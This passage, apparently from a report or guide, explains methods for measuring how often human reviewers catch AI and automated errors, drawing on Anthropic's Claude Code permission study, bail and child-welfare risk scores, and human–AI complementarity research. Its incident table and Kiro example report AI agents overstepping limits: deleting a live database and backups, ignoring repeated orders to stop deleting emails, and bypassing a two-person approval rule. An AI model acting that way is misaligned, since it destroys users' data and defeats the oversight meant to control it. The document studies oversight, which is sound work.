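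The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be due to chance. If those rates are right, d′ was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, so a change of threshold may not fully explain the result. In the session, the radiologists also knew that they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, since people should try harder when they think the patients are real. Only one radiologist read each planted case in the clinic, so the 30% miss rate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 44%.

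#### Each type of error has its own frequency

A type of error can be rare even when errors in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see.

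A controlled experiment avoids that problem. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a T or an O among similar-looking letters. Each target appeared in 10% of 150 ordinary displays. In one round, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target, and 80% of these had the same letter. Students then found that letter in 78.9% of the ordinary displays where it appeared, compared with 70.5% in a round without the extra displays. For the other letter, the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% could have been due to chance.

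In another of their experiments, the extra displays contained only one of the two letters, and students got no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often, which may explain the result. The extra displays helped even when students received no feedback on them.

If the lender plants many figures from the wrong column, the clerk will probably start looking for that mistake. She will catch more of the planted errors and more of the system's own wrong-column errors, but not necessarily more errors of other types. Her measured catch rate will be higher than her catch rate before the planting began, so the lender still won't know how many errors she used to miss.

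She might also have become more inclined to reject figures in general. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms, but these were very rare in their task. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which bursts of frequent targets raised both detection and false alarms. Airports may get less of this benefit because projected threats may not look real enough to make screeners think threats are more common, according to a briefing from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats.

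Seeds should therefore be rare, which makes seeding slow. If the lender changes one figure in 200, the share of wrong figures rises from 5% to about 5.5%. At that frequency, the clerk would need to check about 49,000 figures to encounter the 246 seeds needed to measure an 80% catch rate to within 5 percentage points. Several clerks could share the work, but the lender would then need more seeds because clerks differ in skill. The lender could also plant seeds at two frequencies for a while and see whether the catch rate changes.

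### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

The AI company Anthropic tested how well people review a coding assistant's actions by planting one error per person. The assistant, Claude Code, can run commands on a programmer's computer, and in manual mode it asks for permission first. Anthropic described the test in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the study was about how they responded to permission requests. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving it did no damage.

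Only 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
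| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column matters most to anyone who wants people to back up an automated check. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the check missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Adding the testers' refusals to the check's would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943. Because 6 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, but even at 11%, testers would have missed most of the commands that the check missed.

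Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. They may have learned to approve without reading after a long run of harmless requests. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to approve from the start. Choosing the moment of the swap at random would have reduced this problem, but Anthropic does not report how it was chosen.

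The difference between the two jobs helps explain the contrast with the 88% at the European airport. Screeners are paid to look for threats, know that the system plants them, and can be taken off screening if they miss too many, whereas a permission request interrupts a programmer's work.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the figures in an announcement that the automated check would replace manual approval as the default for many customers, and poor human performance supported that decision. The company does not report how many different commands the study used. If there were only a few, the 13.6% depends heavily on which ones it chose.

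The testers were also not working on their own projects. Someone who assumes a test environment contains nothing valuable has little reason to refuse a destructive command, but might be far more careful with a company's live database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more attentive than a programmer working unobserved.

Each tester got one seed, so their results are independent, and the sample is large enough to estimate the average catch rate for these commands at between about 12% and 16%. But the results don't show whether a seventh of the testers read every request or all of them read about a seventh of their requests. An employer would need to know, because in the first case it could pick better reviewers, and in the second it would have to change how it asks them to review.

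The most serious gap is that the testers' false alarm rate is missing. If they also refused 13.6% of the safe commands, they could not tell dangerous commands from safe ones and their d′ would be zero, but if they refused 1%, their d′ would be about 1.2. Claude Code's ordinary users reject about 3% of permission requests, but those are different people judging different commands. The vendor could have filled this gap by recording the testers' answers to the harmless requests in the same sessions.

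## Estimate catch rates from operating records

Planting errors takes preparation, and somebody has to remove every planted error in time. Most offices already have records of what their checkers did on thousands of ordinary cases that they could use instead. But calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many errors the checkers missed, which these records may not show. The lender's software, for example, stores every figure the clerk approved or changed, but not how many of the approved figures were wrong.

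### What the logs contain

| Record | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals and overrides | The clerk's verdict on each figure | Whether the verdict was right |
| Edits | The old value and the new one | Whether the new value is correct |
| Review times | How long each form was open | Whether she was reading it |
| Appeals and complaints | Errors that somebody outside the office objected to | Errors that nobody noticed or minded |
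| Incident reports | Errors that did visible harm | Errors she caught in time, and harm that nobody traced to an error |

Customers are also more likely to complain about errors that hurt them. When the system entered costs of €3.8 million instead of €4.6 million, it made the borrower look more profitable. A borrower who gets a loan as a result is unlikely to report the mistake, but one who is refused because of an overstated cost may well complain. An office that counted only complaints would conclude that its errors mostly hurt customers.

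### Approval rates for coding agents

Some of the largest logs come from coding agents such as Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of the assistant's requests for permission to act. In August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97% and took it as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The company's test with planted commands supports that suspicion, but the approval rate alone does not.

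| Dangerous commands among the 1,000 | Dangerous commands rejected | Safe commands rejected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| 60 | 30 | 0 | 50% |
| 60 | 6 | 24 | 10% |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 0% |

The log is the same in all four cases. Knowing how many commands were dangerous would help only if there were more than 30. If there were 300, users could have caught at most 10%, because they rejected only 30 commands. If there were 30 or fewer, any catch rate from 0 to 100% would still be possible.

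Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. If rejections fall from 7% to 3%, users may have become careless, or the assistant may be proposing fewer bad commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's staff intervened 3.3 times per session in December, down from 5.4 in August. Over the same months, the assistant's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they probably had less reason to intervene.

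The log also leaves out commands that ran without a permission request. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have used a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Suppose an assistant attempts 50 dangerous commands and asks permission for 25 of them, and the user rejects 10. She caught 40% of the dangerous commands she was asked about, but 20% of all the dangerous commands attempted.

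Users reject plans much more often, at a rate of 39%. A plan is the assistant's outline of the work it intends to do. Anthropic takes the 39% rate as evidence of closer scrutiny, which is plausible because a plan is easier to read than a shell command and comes before the work begins. But users may also reject sound plans because they prefer another approach, and plans may contain more mistakes than single commands do.

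#### Interruptions by experienced users

Users can also interrupt the assistant while it works. Anthropic found that people who had used it for about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the assistant), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also approved everything automatically more often, in over 40% of sessions compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble.

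Some of those interruptions had nothing to do with errors. The company had its AI model, Claude, sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the assistant was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupted to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

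For privacy reasons, nobody at Anthropic could read the sessions to check Claude's labels. Experienced users may also give the assistant harder tasks, which would need more interruptions even if these users didn't watch it more closely. And people who stay for hundreds of sessions may have interrupted more often from the start.

Some logs don't clearly show whether a person was involved. Anthropic used Claude to examine nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. A manual check found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats these estimates as upper limits.

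### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also used its records to compare manual approval with its automated check. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how harmful the assistant's actions were, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for them. A 7 meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

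These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and the company does not report what share of all sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automated ones, and no other session did serious harm, the rate of serious harm would be 0.63 per 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 per 1,000 automated ones. The automated check would then look slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode. If people who work on live databases prefer to approve commands themselves, manual sessions would offer more chances to do serious damage.

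The model's grading errors could distort the comparison in either direction. If it wrongly marked 2% of harmless sessions in both groups as seriously harmful, the true shares would be about 4.4% for manual sessions and 0.4% for sessions with the automated check. Serious harm would then be about 11 times as common in the manual sessions, not 2.6 times as the published shares suggest. If the grading was more lenient for sessions with the automated check, the published shares would overstate how much worse the manual sessions were. Anthropic reports no comparison between the model's grades and human ones. The shares are also not catch rates, because they count the harm that got through but not the dangerous commands that users or the check stopped.

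An earlier test of the automated check had a similar gap. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the assistant had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. Anthropic found each case because an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The test therefore excluded actions that an employee approved and nobody questioned, and the check may do worse on those.

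### Audit a random sample of approvals

A random audit can supply the missing number, through the same calculation that corrects for partial verification bias. Suppose the lender's clerks correct 300 errors in a month and approve 10,000 figures. An auditor rechecks a random 500 of the approved figures against the borrowers' reports and finds 10 errors, or 2%. That implies about 200 errors in all 10,000, so the clerks caught about 300 of 500 errors, or 60%. In general:

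catch rate = errors caught / (errors caught + approvals × errors found in audit / approvals audited)

As with planted errors, somebody also has to confirm that the 300 caught errors were real.

Ten errors in 500 approvals is too few for a precise estimate. It is compatible with a true error rate among the approvals of about 1% to 3.6%, or 96 to 365 missed errors, so the catch rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 76%. An auditor who checked four times as many approvals (2,000) and found 40 errors would roughly halve the uncertainty, narrowing the range to about 52% to 68%.

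Errors can remain even when an audit finds none. A common rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of cases checked, which gives an upper limit on the error rate of 0.6% for 500 clean approvals. Up to 60 errors could therefore remain in the 10,000, so the catch rate could be as low as 83%.

The lender can make better use of the auditor's time by having them check a larger share of the approvals that seem risky. Suppose clerks approved 2,000 of the figures in under five seconds. The auditor checks 250 of these and 250 of the other 8,000.

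| Time to approve | Approved | Audited | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under five seconds | 2,000 | 250 | 15 | 120 |
| Five seconds or more | 8,000 | 250 | 2 | 64 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 17 | 184 |

The clerks missed about 184 errors and caught 300, a catch rate of 62%. Ignoring that the auditor deliberately checked more of the fast approvals would mean treating 17 errors in 500 as typical, which gives an estimate of 340 missed errors and a catch rate of 47%. Checking more of the fast approvals helps only if they contain more errors. Beck and colleagues found no such difference in their experiment with emissions figures, so the lender should try the approach on a small sample first.

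Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited their own search in this way in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They searched two public collections of AI incidents, with 3,754 records in total, for failures between people and AI agents. The search selected 979 records, and 695 incidents remained after they removed duplicates and unsuitable cases. They then screened a random 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had not selected and found 23 more incidents that belonged in the study.

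Of the audited records, 8.2% were misses. Applied to all 2,775 records, that rate implies about 228 missed incidents, so the search found about 75% of all incidents, with a plausible range of 68% to 82%. A low error rate among rejected or approved items can still mean many errors when there are many items.

### Compare what two reviewers find

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missed errors from the overlap between two reviewers' findings. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch has marks. To count errors, two people review the same work without seeing each other's notes, and someone confirms that each finding is a real error.

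Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 errors and the second finds 30, with 20 in common. The first reviewer found 20 of the second's 30, which suggests that she catches two-thirds of errors. If her 40 are two-thirds of the total, there are 60:

total errors = first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors / errors in common = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The second reviewer found half of the estimated 60 errors. Together the reviewers found 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. Allowing only for chance, the total is somewhere between the low 50s and the mid-70s. Mills's estimate uses the same reasoning, with planted bugs in place of one reviewer's findings.

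The method assumes that an error the first reviewer misses is no harder for the second to find than one the first catches. If another 40 errors broke a rule neither reviewer knew, the first would still find 40 errors and the second 30, with 20 in common. The estimate would still be 60 errors when there were 100, and the first reviewer's catch rate would appear to be 67% when it was 40%.

This can happen even if each reviewer has some chance of finding every error. Suppose each reviewer finds 80% of 50 easy errors and 20% of 50 hard ones.

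| | Real errors | Found by each reviewer | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 50 | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| Hard errors | 50 | 10 | 2 | 50 |
| All errors together | 100 | 50 | 34 | 74 |

A single estimate calculated from all the errors together is about a quarter too low. Separate calculations for easy and hard errors give the right answer, but the estimate for hard errors depends on just two errors that both reviewers found. If they had three in common, it would fall from 50 to 33. The estimate will be too high if reviewers concentrate on different things. For example, if one mainly checks dates and the other mainly checks amounts, they will find few of the same errors.

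The method also can't account for errors that neither source could have recorded. Wang and colleagues searched two incident collections and compared 20 incidents from one with 16 from the other, all with "agent" in the title. Only six appeared in both. The formula gives a total of about 53 incidents, of which the two collections together had 30. But both collections rely on public reports, so the 53 could at best be an estimate of publicised incidents, which would exclude any error that a company quietly fixed.

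### Child-welfare workers and faulty risk scores

Public agencies' records have occasionally let researchers learn more without an audit. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault caused child-welfare workers to see some wrong risk scores, and researchers could later calculate what the scores should have been. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how workers responded to the wrong scores.

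The workers answer a hotline and decide whether each report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20, which a statistical model calculated from official records. If the model predicted that a child was especially likely to be removed from home, the screen also labelled an investigation "mandatory", although a worker could still decline with a supervisor's approval. The fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so the score sometimes left out part of a family's history. The study covers 11,802 reports, excluding those that the county was legally required to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

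Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, so they overrode 34% of all the labels and 43% of the wrong ones. If the 43% is a catch rate, the false alarm rate must be somewhat below 34%. Those rates imply a d′ only slightly above 0.2, so the workers could barely tell right labels from wrong ones, although needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from acting on their doubts.

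Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.8. Among the investigated cases, the county provided services in more than half of those with underestimated scores and in 15% of the others. This suggests that many of the extra investigations were worthwhile, although nobody knows what investigators would have found in the cases that workers turned away.

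The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the original records, so they could see reasons to investigate even when the faulty score left them out. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and question whether people hired later would do as well. An office whose staff can no longer see the source records should not expect a similar result.

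"Wrong" here also means only that the score differed from the model's corrected score. A low-scoring child can still be in danger, and workers were never supposed to follow the score in every case. The corrected scores also came from later records, some of which had changed because the case had developed, for instance when officials identified a different suspected abuser. Workers could not have known about those changes when the call came in.

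### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines overrides that judges made for their own reasons, not because of a software fault. It covers 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

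To test whether the overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, as the contraction method does. Some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so the researchers couldn't observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used those judges' results to estimate how the whole low-scoring group would have behaved.

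On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by overriding it at random.

The judges who did better and those who did worse overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. A court could not have told them apart by monitoring override rates. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

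The estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm depends heavily on cases having been assigned almost at random. Without that, Angelova and colleagues could only have said that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse, depending on how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. The estimate also assumes that judges want only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests, which are the outcomes they are legally supposed to consider. And it measures the net effect of judges' choices, so it does not show what share of the algorithm's wrong recommendations they stopped.

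Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a competitive election, judges who were on the ballot became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their previous behavior.

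In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases where judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases where they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes how a decision could affect the judge, perhaps because a judge who follows one expects less blame if things go wrong. If so, some of the agreement in a court's records reflects judges' concern about blame. An office may have the same problem if it makes staff justify each override but not each approval.

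### How errors escape, according to incident collections

Incident collections describe individual failures in much more detail than approval logs do. Wang and colleagues sorted their 695 incidents into 12 types of failure, and an incident could belong to more than one. Four types concern what happens after an agent makes a mistake and roughly correspond to steps the clerk has to complete.

| Type of failure | Incidents | Example |
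|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the error before it affects other people or later work | 152 | Deloitte gave an Australian government department a report with invented references, which an outside academic spotted after publication |
| Somebody notices, but too late to stop the action | 60 | A coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds |
| Somebody tries to stop the agent or take over, and fails | 42 | An agent went on deleting a user's emails after she had repeatedly told it to stop |
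| Nobody can undo the damage | 42 | An agent erased a whole section of a disk with a command that bypassed the recycle bin |

In another incident, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and rebuilt part of a system, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. A catch rate calculated from approval records would leave out a change like this, because no reviewer had a chance to reject it.

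The counts cannot be turned into rates. The first row makes up 22% of the incidents, but people do not necessarily miss 22% of agents' errors. Errors rarely make the news if a reviewer caught them before they did any harm, or if nobody has noticed them yet. Even the 152 "undetected" failures are in the collection only because somebody eventually detected them. Journalists also prefer dramatic stories about well-known products.

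The two collections also lack details that would help explain why the checks failed. According to Wang and colleagues, neither records how independently the agent was working, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether any step required human approval, or whether anyone could reverse the result. An office can record these details in its own incident reports and use the reports to decide which approvals to audit and which errors to plant.

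## Test whether the human and the AI miss the same errors

Suppose the lender's system gets 10% of figures wrong. A clerk who extracts the same figures without seeing the system's answers also gets 10% wrong. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and expect both to be wrong on only 1% of figures. But the second rate has to be the clerk's error rate on the figures the system gets wrong, which may be much higher than her average:

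share of joint misses = AI's error rate × human's error rate on the cases the AI gets wrong

The table shows two possible results for 1,000 figures, with the same separate error rates.

| | Both wrong | Only the system wrong | Only the clerk wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 |
| Overlapping errors | 60 | 40 | 40 | 860 |

The clerk gets 90 of the system's 100 wrong figures right if their errors are independent, but only 40 if their errors overlap, which raises the number of errors both miss from 10 to 60.

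The clerk and the system can make the same errors even if neither influences the other. Suppose 200 of the figures come from badly scanned pages, where the clerk and the system are each wrong 40% of the time, and 800 come from clear pages, where each is wrong 2.5% of the time. Each still makes 100 errors. If their errors are independent within each kind of page, both will be wrong on about 32 of the badly scanned figures and hardly any of the clear ones. That is more than three times the 10 joint misses you would expect from their overall error rates. Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo and Eugenio Alberdi built reliability models on this principle for computer-aided mammography, in which software marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray for a human reader.

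### Opportunity, risk and error correlation

To measure the overlap, an office needs a reference answer for each case, the AI's answer, and an answer from someone who has not seen the AI's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses the following measures, applied here to the 1,000 figures.

| Measure | Meaning | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
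|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Share of cases where the human is right and the AI is wrong | 9% | 4% |
| Risk | Share of cases where the AI is right and the human is wrong | 9% | 4% |
| Human accuracy given AI error | Share of the AI's wrong cases that the human gets right | 90% | 40% |
| Error correlation | How far the errors coincide beyond chance (0 is not at all, 1 is completely) | 0 | 0.56 |

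If a is the AI's error rate, h is the human's and b is the share of cases where both are wrong, then:

error correlation = (b − a·h) / √[a(1 − a)·h(1 − h)]

Opportunity and risk limit how accurate the pair can be. Someone who always picked the right answer when either the human or the AI had it would be more accurate than the AI by the opportunity and more accurate than the human by the risk. The gain over the better of the two is therefore the smaller of opportunity and risk. With overlapping errors, even perfect selection would raise accuracy only from 90% to 94%.

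Once people have seen the AI's answer, human accuracy given AI error is the same as the correction rate.

A human checker can catch few of the AI's errors even when the correlation between their errors is low. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, independent errors would have produced about 100 joint misses, and there were 110. The correlation was therefore close to zero, but the testers added little because they approved nearly everything.

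### 3,957 items judged by people and AI

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited through Prolific. The items came from eight datasets. For example, people judged whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people judged each item without help, and three more judged it with each of two kinds of AI help. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

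Without help, these committees were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), and the reverse was true on 15.5% (the risk). Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would therefore give 78.0% accuracy, the limit for this pairing. Both were wrong on the remaining 22%, compared with the 13% that independent errors would produce. The results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash were similar, with an opportunity of 13.2% and a limit of 76.6%.

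People were more useful partners for either model than the other model was. On Shi and colleagues' held-out test items, errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models and at 0.60 between the two models. Always choosing the better of Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would give 74.9% accuracy on those items, compared with 78% to 79% for either model paired with people. Gemini was more accurate than the committees on several datasets, but the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight. An office that picks the most accurate second checker may therefore get one that makes the same mistakes as the first.

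The people and the models also made different kinds of mistakes. On simple robot tasks, the committees correctly refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused only two that they accepted. In reports from a simulated trading agent, Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest messages deceptive that the committees judged correctly, while the committees wrongly flagged two that Sonnet judged correctly. But Sonnet also caught four deceptive messages that the committees missed, and the committees caught none that Sonnet missed. On these reports, the committees would not help an office catch more deception, but they would reduce false alarms.

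The 12.7% opportunity partly reflects how the researchers chose the items. They reviewed more than 40 datasets, looking for ones where a trial model scored below 70%, so that people would have errors to correct. They rejected one test of hidden vulnerabilities in code because the model scored 95.8%. On work like that, the opportunity could not exceed about 4%, however good the people were.

### When people see the AI's answers

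The study used two kinds of help. The first showed people Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, each with a short reason but without Sonnet's confidence. In the second, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest for the person, who could also change Gemini's answers.

| Help | Human accuracy where the AI was wrong | Human accuracy where the AI was right | Overall human accuracy |
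|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers from Sonnet | 36.7% → 20.6% | about 76% → 84% | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 36.2% → 21.8% | about 78% → 89% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because people did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. But the opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7% with Sonnet's help and from 13.2% to about 8% with Gemini's, a harm that the last column doesn't show. Perfect selection could then reach only about 72% and 71%, so the help removed much of the reason for having people judge the items.

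Even with several answers to choose from, people rarely corrected Sonnet's mistakes. When its top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, they picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception dataset and 16% on the dataset of preferred replies. Gemini's method was supposed to give people the uncertain parts of a task, but on the largest dataset, about cultural knowledge, it filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

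In one of the trading reports, the agent told its manager about insider tips it had received. All three people who worked without help correctly said the message was not deceptive. Sonnet's list included the wrong answer that the message was deceptive because it hid the real reason for the trade. All three people who saw the list chose that answer. They were less confident than the people without help, so they seem to have followed the suggestion despite having doubts.

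#### What the comparison can support

These falls of 14 to 16 points are for committees of three, and a majority vote can exaggerate a change in individual accuracy. If three people are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, so a 20-point fall becomes a 30-point one. For individual raters, Shi and colleagues report falls of 12.6 points with Sonnet's help and 10.8 with Gemini's, although these averages also give every dataset equal weight. The individual figures are more relevant to an office with one reviewer per case.

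The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of randomly assigning people to them. On the robot tasks, 11 people worked without help and 43 with Gemini's smaller questions, so a few unusually good or bad raters could have affected the comparison. The two kinds of help also came from different models, and nobody can tell from the results whether the kind of help or the model mattered.

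An item also counted as an AI error if the model's standalone answer was wrong, whatever people saw on the screen, so the 20.6% is not the share of wrong suggestions that people rejected. For two datasets, the standalone models could search the web, but the versions that helped people could not. On one of these, a set of factual questions, committee accuracy fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's list, perhaps because the list was often worse than Sonnet's standalone answer.

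Committee size can distort this kind of study too. Some older data had no label for the kind of help, and the software counted it as unassisted. On the factual questions, this gave the unassisted group about seven answers per item and the assisted groups about three. Larger committees vote more accurately, so the help appeared to have the opposite effect until Shi and colleagues removed the extra answers.

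#### The May 2026 study

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a gain from AI help, unlike Shi and colleagues, who found a loss. They showed people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with explanations, on items where the model was least confident. On the 122 test items, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The table splits these items by whether the model's main answer was right.

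| | Items | Without help | With two suggestions | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 (5.8 to 29.0) |
| AI wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 (−2.2 to 12.7) |

Most of the improvement came from people accepting right answers. When the AI was wrong, the change was not statistically significant, and people still adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Xu and colleagues conclude that the suggestions caused over-reliance.

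The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. The two changes differ by 12 points, but their intervals imply a margin of error of about 14 points on that difference, so the difference could be due to chance. Unlike in the October study, people also did not get worse on the items the AI got wrong. Their accuracy had less room to fall, since they got only 19% of these items right without help. The AI's second suggestion could also be right when its main answer was wrong, which would explain why 22% of the people who adopted a suggestion on these items were right.

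### Let software choose between the two answers

An organisation can preserve people's independent judgement by collecting their answers and the AI's separately, then having software choose between them. The correct answer isn't known at that point, so the software usually chooses based on confidence. For example, it may use the human answer whenever the AI's confidence is below a threshold.

Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. On average, automatic selection was 0.3 points less accurate than whichever source was better alone. This figure understates the gap, because they picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

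The main problem is that the models were often confident when they were wrong. A randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For Gemini, it was 68%. On the unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that the committees got right. A rule that treated repeated answers as a sign of confidence kept Sonnet's answer in all 39. Another rule chose Gemini's answer every time, so it missed all 418 available human corrections.

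In Xu and colleagues' study, automatic selection raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. It had less room to improve accuracy because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. On the 306 items about detecting deceptive or manipulative AI behaviour, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, and adjusting the confidence scores could not fix this.

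Selection has worked on at least one task. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people and an AI checked 1,918 sentences from real chatbot responses for factual accuracy. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and the majority of human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the human answers for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues used the same sentences to choose the confidence threshold and to measure the gain, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new sentences.

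They then gave people search results and quotations that the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. On the 280 sentences, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose further where the AI was right but was significantly lower than that of unaided people where it was wrong.

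When raters saw only the evidence, automatic selection reached 91.3% accuracy. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more experienced raters, the combined accuracy was 90.3% when they worked without help, and seeing the evidence no longer gave a significant benefit. When they saw the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence, they were less accurate than when they worked alone.

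### AI critics and invented flaws

An AI critic points out possible flaws in an output to a human reviewer, who decides whether they are real. CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 to find bugs in code, is an early example. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They also say that a more thorough critic tends to invent more flaws.

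Two critics that argue opposite sides might let the reviewer spot an invented flaw. Jain and colleagues tested this by showing people AI arguments both for and against a sentence's accuracy. People's judgments did not get significantly worse where the AI's own verdict was wrong, but they did not improve where it was right either. People may have ignored both arguments.

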